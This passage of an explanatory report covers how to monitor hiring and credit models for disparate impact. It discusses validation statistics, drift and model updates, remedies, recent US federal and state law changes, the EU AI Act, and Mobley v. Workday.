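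4. The study covered experienced white workers, while the applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white.

A vendor that trains a model on a client's best current employees and uses it to screen beginners risks the third and fourth faults. The cutoff score also needs its own justification. *Notes on Albemarle Paper v. Moody and Washington v. Davis* cites the Guidelines' provision that cutoff scores should be consistent with the normal proficiency of the workforce, so an employer that raises its cutoff can't simply rely on the old study.

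### How well selection tests predict performance

The usual measure of criterion validity is the correlation between scores and performance, which runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. If scores and performance both follow bell curves and an employer hires the top half of applicants by score, 67% of the people hired will be above-average performers at a correlation of 0.51 and 60% at 0.31, compared with 50% if the employer hired at random.

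Those two correlations are the old and new estimates for tests of general mental ability, and psychologists disagree about which is more accurate. The old one comes from a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter, cited more than 6,500 times. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues concluded that most such estimates were too high. The next table is based on their follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023).

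| Predictor | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Estimated level exceeded in 90% of settings | White–Black difference in average score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.32 |

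The dispute is about range restriction. Employers see the performance only of people they hired, whose scores are usually more alike than those of all applicants, and this lowers the correlation. The simplest correction is

corrected r = rU / √[1 + r²(U² − 1)]

where r is the correlation among employees and U is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores. If r is 0.30 and employees' scores are 70% as spread out as applicants', the corrected figure is 0.41. If they are 90% as spread out, it is 0.33.

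Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier researchers took large corrections for range restriction from predictive studies, where the test often helped decide who was hired, and applied them to concurrent studies, which make up about 80% of the evidence. Employees in a concurrent study were hired by other means, so their scores on the new test should vary nearly as much as applicants' scores. Sackett and colleagues prefer not to correct for range restriction without good data on it.

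Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, reply that missing data doesn't mean the restriction is absent. They cite older reviews in which the two designs produced similar correlations, and figures in which the spread of employees' cognitive test scores averages about 70% of applicants'. They would estimate applicants' spread from national norms, adjusted downward. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, also defend ability tests.

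Newer data support smaller corrections for range restriction, at least for recent studies. In *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) analysed 649 correlations for ability tests from four periods and found that corrections are now minimal in about 75% of cases. Applicants for the same occupation have become more alike as education has expanded, so national norms overstate how much their abilities vary.

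An operator of a deployed model can avoid most of this argument. The old studies lacked the spread of applicants' scores, but the operator can calculate it from the decision log, which contains every applicant's score.

### How long the evidence lasts and how far it travels

Steel and Fariborzi also found that the correlations had dropped sharply. At the extreme, ability scores explained 42.3% of the variation in performance in the older data (a correlation of about 0.65) and 2.6% in the newer data (about 0.16). They attribute the drop to employers filtering applicants by degree, which leaves less variation in ability for a test to detect. A validation study can therefore become outdated even if neither the test nor the job has changed.

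Validity can also decline as the same people spend longer in a job. Hulin, Henry and Noon (1990), in *Adding a Dimension*, combined studies that measured performance repeatedly and found that the median correlation fell by 0.29 between the first measurement and the last, after corrections. A fall that large would remove nearly all of the 0.31 validity now estimated for ability tests. But the studies range from laboratory tasks lasting an hour or two to careers lasting decades, so the figure isn't an annual rate of decline. It does mean that a model validated against ratings after three months may not predict who will perform well after three years.

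The Guidelines set no expiry date for a validity study, but they treat changes in the job and in the labour market as reasons to review it. An alert traced to a new applicant pool is evidence of such a change.

Researchers also disagree about whether evidence from one workplace applies to another. Hulin and colleagues summarise earlier reviews, which attributed most of the variation in validity between organisations to small samples, imprecise measurement and range restriction. Sackett and colleagues find considerable variation even after corrections. They estimate that structured interviews have the highest average validity, but that their validity is below 0.18 in one setting in ten. A vendor that relies on an average, or on a study at another client, should at least show that the jobs require the same skills, and should test the model separately at any client with enough hires.

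### Whether a score means the same for both groups

A score can predict performance well overall and still be systematically wrong about one group. The standard check, which the psychologist Anne Cleary proposed in 1968, fits a regression to employees' scores and performance:

performance = a + b × score + c × group + d × score × group

where group is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. If c and d are both zero, one line fits everybody and the same score predicts the same performance in both groups. If c isn't zero, one group does better than the other at every score. If d isn't zero, an extra point on the score is worth more in one group than in the other.

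Suppose the fitted lines are

group A's rating = 30 + 0.5 × score

group B's rating = 35 + 0.5 × score

An employer that wants people with an expected rating of 60 and sets its cutoff from group A's line will require a score of 60. But someone in group B with a score of 50 also has an expected rating of 60. The employer turns away everyone in group B who scores between 50 and 60, although their expected ratings are at least as high as those of people it accepts from group A. If c were −5, the model would overrate group B, and someone in that group with a score of 60 would have an expected rating of only 55.

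Cleary's test applies the calibration comparison to a continuous outcome. By this test, the hiring screen overrates group B a year after launch. A single regression line can fit both groups even when their selection rates differ widely, so a model can pass Cleary's test and fail the four-fifths rule. A model can also pass because the supervisors' ratings contain the same bias as its scores.

Small groups are again the main obstacle. If individual ratings typically fall 15 points from the line and the two groups have similar scores, a study with 200 employees from group A and 50 from group B has a standard error of about 2.4 points for c, just small enough for the 5-point difference above to be significant. With 20 employees from group B, the standard error is about 3.5 points and the same difference wouldn't be significant. Hulin and colleagues report little evidence that validity differs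 between groups, but add that most studies had very little power to detect a difference.

### Validating a model that keeps changing

The Guidelines date from 1978, when a test stayed the same until its publisher printed a new edition. If a vendor updates its model every month, reading the Guidelines literally would require a new validation study for each version. That is rarely feasible, because an employer would need performance data on about 1,130 people hired under each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in validity from 0.31 to 0.20.

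Vendors may be tempted to argue that a new version is valid because its scores closely match the old ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems. If the old scores have a correlation of r with performance and of s with the new scores, the new version's validity can be anywhere in the range

rs ± √[(1 − r²)(1 − s²)]

With r = 0.31 and s = 0.95, the updated model's validity could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.59, so in principle an update could remove all of the model's validity even though the old and new scores are highly correlated. With s = 0.99, the range is 0.17 to 0.44. This is possible because correlations in hiring are typically low, so most of what the score measures is unrelated to performance.

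A better approach is to keep a set of past applicants with known outcomes, exclude it from training, and test every version on it before release. The employer can add each new cohort once its outcomes are available. This method costs little and compares versions on the same people, so it needs fewer people than separate studies would. It still has the selective labels problem, because there are no outcomes for people whom the old version rejected and the new one would accept, and the update matters most for them. An employer can fill that gap by accepting a few applicants at random.

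Replaying each version also reveals changes in disparity before release. Narla cites Ajarra and Basu, who calculate how many labelled cases an auditor needs to check whether selection rates are equal when the owner may keep updating the model. They also work out which updates keep those rates equal. Minor updates may then need only the standard test set, while a new type of input or outcome needs a new criterion study.

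### Choosing a response

| Response | When it helps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the model | The harm is serious and the cause is unknown | The process that replaces it may have a larger disparity |
| Restore the old version | A replay shows that the update caused the gap | The old version may no longer suit current applicants |
| Retrain on recent data | The link between inputs and outcomes has changed | Most of the data comes from the larger group and from people the model accepted |
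| Remove or replace an input | An input is faulty, or widens the gap without improving predictions | Other inputs may carry the same information |
| Move the cutoff for everyone | The new cutoff fits the job better | The impact ratio and the difference in rates can move in opposite directions |
| Search for another model | The model is valid but a similar one might have less disparity | A model can look better by chance |

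Davis and colleagues tracked surgical models and found that recalibrating them on everyone's data did not reliably close gaps between groups. Setting a separate cutoff for each group is also technically possible, but US law forbids it for employment tests.

The search for another model corresponds to the third step of a disparate impact case. In *Albemarle*, the Court described that step as showing that another selection device would also serve the employer's interest in a capable workforce, without having a similar racial effect. The dispute over validity has practical consequences for this search. According to *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, by Berry, Lievens and colleagues, the conventional wisdom was that giving ability tests less weight reduces adverse impact but makes selection much less valid.

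The table below combines an ability test with a structured interview, using the 2022 estimates and assuming the two scores correlate at 0.2 within each group. The ratios are for an employer that selects half of its white applicants.

| Weights | Validity | Black–white impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ability test only | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Equal weights | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Interview counts three times as much | 0.47 | 0.66 |
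| Interview only | 0.42 | 0.82 |

Weighting the interview three times as heavily, instead of equally, raises the ratio from 0.51 to 0.66 and barely lowers validity. With the 1998 estimates, the same change would lower validity from 0.66 to 0.61. An employer that rejected this alternative because the old figures showed too large a loss of validity might have to reconsider. However, interviews take far more staff time than tests, and a vendor screening a million people can't interview them all.

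With a statistical model, a developer can train many versions with different inputs, weights or random starting points, drop those that predict noticeably worse, and compare the disparities of the rest. The developer then needs to test the chosen version on new data, because its smaller disparity may be due to chance. If 100 versions all had a true impact ratio of 0.76 and their measured ratios varied independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best would typically measure about 0.84 and seem to pass the four-fifths rule. The search also has to keep up with updates to the model, which it failed to do at Upstart.

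### Whether corrections survive a shift

Developers can also correct a model by changing its training data, adding a fairness constraint during training, or adjusting its decisions afterwards. Deho and colleagues combined seven such methods with standard models to make 22 corrected versions. They trained each version on early data and tested it on data from two later periods. No method kept both its accuracy and its fairness across all the datasets and measures.

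On data from one university course, the version with the widest gap in selection rates in the first two periods had the narrowest gap in the third, which fell during the pandemic. Prejudice Remover, a method that penalises unequal treatment during training, was the most robust. It kept the gap in error rates close to zero on bank fraud data, but the most important inputs in that data had barely shifted. Two of the five datasets had no dates, so Deho and colleagues shifted them artificially. The study provides better evidence that corrections can fail than of how often they fail.

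Whether a correction remains valid also depends on the type of shift. If only base rates change, Asiaee and Aryan's result means that a correction that equalised error rates still equalises them exactly, but one that equalised selection rates doesn't.

Taturyan and colleagues try to build in stability from the start by training 30 models on data reweighted to contain different proportions of each group. They then mix the models so that the overall selection rate stays close to a target whatever the proportions. One such mixture, trained on Californian income data and tested on 11 other states, kept its overall selection rate closer to the target than rival methods did. On another income dataset, it lost more accuracy than the rivals when narrowing the gap between groups. A change in the groups' shares doesn't alter that gap, so the method's only added protection over an ordinary fairness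 constraint is for the overall rate. It doesn't protect against changes within a group.

### The case for and against automatic correction

Each decision made while a committee investigates an alert may harm someone, and software can respond within hours. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* provides some support for letting software respond automatically. Recalibrating scores by group reduced the average gap in selection rates by 2.6 percentage points without changing how well the model ranked borrowers. But the study was partly a simulation, and the racial gaps were already small before recalibration.

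Narla's results are less encouraging. Setting separate cutoffs for each group narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it had been below 5. When Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data, the gap narrowed in 13 of the 14 large-gap cases. The last failure disappeared when Narla chose the cutoffs on data the model hadn't been trained on. Most failures at large gaps were therefore avoidable, but an automatic system would need both precautions built in.

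A correction can also even out a model's predictions across groups by treating everyone worse, and an automatic system that tracked only the ratio between groups would record this as a success. One of Narla's credit models had predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The correction brought the ratio to 0.97, but the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, up from under 4%, while only 20% actually defaulted. Part of the rise in predicted defaults came from a change in how Narla set the cutoffs, separate from the fairness constraint.

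The strongest objection is that frequent corrections can create the disparity they are meant to remove. Suppose a model treats two groups equally, and each month's measured gap varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, as it does with 200 decisions per group. If the software cancels last month's measured gap, it creates a real gap of the same size in the opposite direction, typically 5 points. Waiting for a sequential alert and correcting only part of the gap would reduce the problem. Neither precaution helps if a data error caused the measured gap, because the correction will outlast the error and create a real disparity.

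Automating a step is easier to defend when the operator can reverse it and has already tested it. Software can block an update that fails the standard test set, restore the previous version when a replay shows that an update widened the gap, or send borderline cases to a person. Changing how applicants are scored creates a new selection procedure with no evidence of validity, so a person who has seen the diagnosis should make that decision.

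## Whether the law requires, permits or forbids monitoring

No US federal statute requires or forbids employers to monitor hiring models for disparities. Employers have monitored mainly to find disparities early, because they may have to justify them in court. Since April 2025 the federal government has been trying to narrow liability for them, while several states and the European Union have adopted their own rules.

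### Federal enforcement since 2025

In Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. The Justice Department quotes the order's claim that the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination when groups have different outcomes. On 9 June 2026, the department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that its disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional. By custom such opinions bind federal agencies, but courts don't have to follow them.

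The EEOC scheduled a final rule for November 2026 that would withdraw the Uniform Guidelines in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October the EEOC had sent the withdrawal to the White House for review, the step before publication. The Guidelines stay in force until a final rule takes effect. The EEOC's rule would not change how other agencies apply them, though OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already removed them from its hiring regulations.

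The EEOC is moving more slowly on the Guidelines' record-keeping duty, which it plans to propose ending separately. Title VII lets the EEOC make binding rules only about procedure, records and reports, so this duty is binding, while the provisions on validation were always guidance (EEOC, 2026). The employers' association DirectEmployers (2026) reported in June that the White House had renewed its approval of these records until June 2029.

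On 21 July, the EEOC (2026) also proposed ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by race and sex, and it took comments until 24 August. It estimates that the reports cost employers almost $275 million a year, and argues that compelling employers to classify people by race, without any allegation of discrimination, may be unconstitutional. The main report for private employers counts employees by job category and leaves out rejected applicants, so it never showed how a model selects people. But ending it would remove one of the main reasons companies have for collecting data on race and sex.

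Several other agencies and programmes have moved the same way. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, gave up disparate impact cases. It argued that they exceed its authority and effectively make companies decide by race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In October, Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026) reported that the EEOC had also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records. Its enforcement plan through 2029 includes a crackdown on disparate impact theories, according to HR Dive. Duane Morris' *OFCCP Finalizes Three Rules Resetting Federal Contractor Affirmative Action Requirements* (2026) explains that federal contractors have had no affirmative action duties based on race or sex since January 2025.

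None of this repeals Title VII, in which Congress set out the three steps of a disparate impact case. Private plaintiffs can still sue under it, and states enforce their own laws. The National Law Review points out that withdrawing the Guidelines may hurt employers, because it removes the accepted method of proving a defence but leaves the claim intact. Courts may still treat the Guidelines' validation principles as persuasive, so an employer that discards its validation studies could lose a case it would otherwise have won.

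### The argument that outcome liability makes employers decide by race

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group. If an employer is liable for that impact regardless of intent, the cheapest way to protect itself is to track its racial totals and adjust decisions until the totals balance. The office argues that because the government may not discriminate by race, it also may not pressure private companies to do so.

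The best evidence for the argument is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2009. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), as did 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). The impact ratios were 0.54 for Black candidates and 0.34 for Hispanic candidates. The difference between the white and Black pass rates has a z-score of 1.9, just short of the usual significance threshold. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw out the results, so nobody was promoted. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

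They won five to four. The Court held that an employer may make a race-based decision to avoid disparate impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. A large gap is not enough, because the employer would still win if the test was job related and no equally valid, less discriminatory alternative was available. New Haven had based its exams on a consultant's job analysis and could not show that it would have lost. The Office of Legal Counsel treats the case as proof of the incentive, since the city discriminated to avoid liability it probably didn't face.

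The Office would cure the problem by treating disparate impact as a way to detect hidden intent. It proposes three limits.

- An employer would have to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and diploma requirements would be presumptively job related.
- A plaintiff would have to show, from the first filing onward, that the specific practice caused the gap.
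- A plaintiff would also have to prove that an alternative with less disparity works equally well, including on cost.

On this reading, an employer could defend the hiring screen without showing any correlation between its scores and good work, as long as using the scores was reasonable. The Guidelines would then require far too much, since they list 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion validation study alone.

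That position is hard to reconcile with the case law and the statute. The practices the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs* were a diploma requirement and a general aptitude test. The Office answers that Duke Power's history created a serious risk of intentional discrimination, but the Court decided the case on the basis that no discriminatory intent had been proved. The 1991 amendments also put the burden of persuasion on the employer, and a presumption that common tests are job related would shift much of that burden back to the plaintiff.

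### The argument that unmeasured barriers stay in place

Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, makes the opposing case in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). Burrows writes that the law forbids only unjustified disparities, protects every race and both sexes, and lets employers keep any requirement the job needs if no less discriminatory alternative exists. The law is valuable because it means someone has to check whether a requirement is justified. In 2021 the EEOC settled with a trucking company that had rejected women as drivers because of a test it could not connect to the job, even though many of them had already done the work successfully.

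A search for intent would often miss such a barrier, and it is even less suited to a statistical model, which can keep people out of work they could do without anyone intending it. The vendor pymetrics had tried to remove disparities from its models, and only a count by position revealed the adverse impact that remained.

The same data weaken the claim that almost every practice has a disparate impact. Most of the positions that Bommasani and colleagues tested showed no adverse impact against Black applicants. The claim is stronger when a court requires only statistical significance and the samples are very large.

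The pressure that the Office of Legal Counsel describes is real, but *Ricci* already makes employers liable for giving in to it. An employer that has validated its model has a defence against both disparate-impact and disparate-treatment suits, because it can justify the disparity and doesn't need to throw out anyone's results. Weakening the duty to validate would also relieve the pressure, but it would let models that predict nothing stay in use.

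### Measuring, redesigning and adjusting scores

Counting selection rates by group is the safest thing an operator might do. The EEOC's constitutional objection is to the government compelling employers to classify people, and the agency says it will still request records when it investigates a complaint. Morgan Lewis' *EEOC Proposes Rescinding Employer Data Reporting Requirements* (2026) reports that the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, has warned employers not to use demographic data "to facilitate unlawful employment discrimination". That warning is about how employers use the data. Foley & Lardner's *With the EEOC Poised to End EEO-1 Reporting, What’s Next for Employers?* (2026) advises that companies may have lawful reasons of their own to collect it, such as checking for pay disparities. A monitor should report rates for every group, because Title VII protects majorities and minorities alike.

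Changing a model for everyone is usually lawful, but the timing and the reason matter. In *Ricci* the Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of all races have a fair opportunity. New Haven acted too late, throwing out the results after candidates had taken the exam and the city had seen the racial breakdown. A hiring model runs continuously, so the nearest equivalent to redesigning a test beforehand is to change the model for future applicants and leave past decisions alone. Fixing a faulty input or dropping one that doesn't predict performance is easy to defend, since the employer would want to do it regardless of the racial totals.

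Choosing one of two equally valid models because it has less disparity is more contested. The Office of Legal Counsel writes that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. But the Office keeps the statute's third step, under which an employer can be liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparity. If adopting that alternative to reduce disparity were illegal, employers would break the law whichever model they chose. The statute therefore seems to permit the choice, though an employer should record why the chosen model predicts performance at least as well as the other.

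A pending Supreme Court case may affect the law on monitoring. On 19 October 2026 the Court agreed to hear parents' challenge to admissions at four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026). The county had begun to consider poverty at applicants' schools, and the share of Asian American students fell. The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian Americans were still not underrepresented compared with the applicant pool. The justices will decide whether people who claim that a race-neutral policy intentionally discriminated against them must show that it harmed their group disproportionately.

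The parents argue that the applicant-pool test would let a government set racial targets and meet them without any inquiry into its motives. The school system replies that its lottery is colour-blind. The dispute is over whether to judge a disparity by its level or by its change. Suppose a redesigned model lowers group A's selection rate from 60% to 52%, while the rate for all applicants is 45%. Group A's rate is still above the pool's, but it has fallen by eight percentage points. If the parents win, group A could find it easier to sue a public body over a redesign that it believes targeted its members. The case concerns the Constitution, which doesn't bind private employers, and it won't decide whether disparate impact claims under Title VII are valid, though courts could still borrow its reasoning.

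Adjusting employment test scores by group is clearly illegal. Congress passed section 703(l) in 1991 to end a practice called race norming. In the 1980s the US Employment Service had reported aptitude scores as percentiles within each racial group, so two people with the same answers could receive different scores. The ban also covers separate cutoffs, bonus points and group-specific recalibration of a hiring score, even when the intentions are good. It is less clear how the ban applies to a developer who uses race while training a model that then scores everyone by one formula without using race as an input.

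Employers have also lost some protection for voluntary corrections. The EEOC's 1979 guidelines allowed affirmative action based on an analysis that revealed actual or potential adverse impact, and an employer that followed them could cite good-faith reliance on them as a defence. The EEOC withdrew the guidelines on 6 July 2026, and DirectEmployers (2026) explains that the defence does not cover actions taken after the withdrawal. An alert from a monitor is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but it does not by itself legally justify giving preference to a group.

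### Laws that require audits or monitoring

| Law | What it requires | After launch | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | An independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, with published results | A new audit each year | Enforced since July 2023 |
| California employment rules | Four years of records from automated decision systems | No set duty, but recent testing can help a defence | In force since October 2025 |
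| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | A risk programme and impact assessments | A yearly review for discrimination | Postponed to June 2026, with a narrower replacement proposed |
| EU AI Act | A monitoring plan and logs for high-risk systems | Throughout the system's life | December 2027 for hiring and credit |

New York's law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although a plaintiff might use the published figure in a lawsuit. Yearly audits are also poorly suited to catching drift, because the law doesn't require anyone to check between them.

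Few employers appear to comply. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires. The others did not necessarily break the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool influences hiring enough to be covered. Enforcement has been weak. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's consumer department had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

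California relies on liability instead of a fixed testing schedule. Its Civil Rights Council made clear that the state's employment discrimination law covers automated systems, including those that vendors run for employers. A court hearing a claim can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results, so an audit done at launch carries less weight as it ages. Illinois has also banned employers, effective January 2026, from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect.

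Colorado's 2024 law came closest of any US law to requiring companies to monitor for emerging disparate impact. Under it, companies that use high-risk systems must review each one for algorithmic discrimination at least once a year and notify the attorney general within 90 days of finding any. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. In March 2026, a working group convened by the governor proposed replacing it with a narrower law focused on notifying the people affected. Companies should check the current text before planning around the 2024 duties.

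The EU AI Act imposes the most continuous monitoring duty. It treats systems for hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits as high-risk. The provider of such a system must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, and check that it still meets the Act's requirements, which include examining training data for bias. If the system keeps learning after launch, the provider must also limit feedback loops in which biased outputs become new inputs. Organisations that use the system must monitor its operation and tell the provider about serious risks. The Act doesn't specify a disparity statistic, a threshold or a testing frequency, so a provider could write a thorough monitoring plan that never compares selection rates across groups. The Act lets providers process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias.

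A 2026 amendment postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

State reporting laws may also keep employers collecting some demographic data if the federal reports end. Jackson Lewis notes that California's pay reports and a new Massachusetts workforce report largely use the federal categories.

### Mobley v. Workday

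The most important US case on AI hiring tools is against a vendor, Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was turned down every time, once less than an hour after applying in the middle of the night. He sued in 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let his disparate impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. If that theory holds, a vendor can be liable for its recommendations even though its customers make the hiring decisions.

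In May 2025 the judge let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that its software processed 1.1 billion rejections in the period at issue. The ruling was preliminary. The judge found only that the applicants had enough in common to proceed together. Workday denies that its tools discriminate.

The federal retreat has little effect on the age claim, because the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age discrimination out of its opinion. But two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants can't bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination statute, although their rulings don't bind a court in California. An employer can also defend an age disparity by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to prove than business necessity. Vendors that monitor only race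 and sex, the categories New York's audit rules require, would have no figures on the age disparity in this case.

### Rules for lenders

Unlike Title VII, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't spell out a disparate impact claim. The doctrine has rested on the Act's regulation and on court decisions. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the doctrine from the regulation. The Bureau can do that without Congress, so lenders need to check the regulation's current wording.

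Other laws still cover much of the same conduct. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages, allows disparate impact claims, though it warned that liability based on statistics alone would raise constitutional problems. States can act too. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million after the state's attorney general alleged that it had failed to test its underwriting model for disparities that hurt Black and Hispanic applicants.

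### Monitoring records as evidence

A plaintiff can ask for an operator's decision logs, test results and internal messages about an alert, and use them against the operator. The National Law Review warns that an operator may also have to hand over a candid self-assessment. Such records would help a plaintiff at the third step if they showed that the employer saw a large gap, knew of an equally good model with a smaller gap and did nothing. If they showed that managers chose a new cutoff to raise one group's total, they would help a plaintiff from another group, as in *Ricci*.

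Lawyers therefore advise employers to commission the analysis through counsel, so that attorney–client privilege protects it. The privilege covers communications made to get legal advice, but a plaintiff can still obtain the underlying decisions and have an expert compute the same ratios. An employer also can't normally cite its testing as proof of good conduct while refusing to disclose the results, so keeping all testing secret works poorly in California, where recent testing is part of the defence.

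Lenders have a legal privilege for self-tests if they correct any problems they find. The privilege covers only tests that create new information, such as sending in people who pose as borrowers. Analyzing existing loan files doesn't qualify, so the privilege gives almost no protection to routine monitoring of a deployed model.

Employers are rarely safer if they don't monitor. The log exists anyway, and a plaintiff's expert may be the first to analyse it, after years of decisions have added to the damages. Once a lawsuit is likely, deleting records can itself bring penalties. Employers can sensibly keep the routine counts as ordinary business records, written without speculation about the law, and ask counsel to direct the investigation when an alert raises a legal question. The file should also show how the employer responded, because a record of an unanswered alert is especially damaging.
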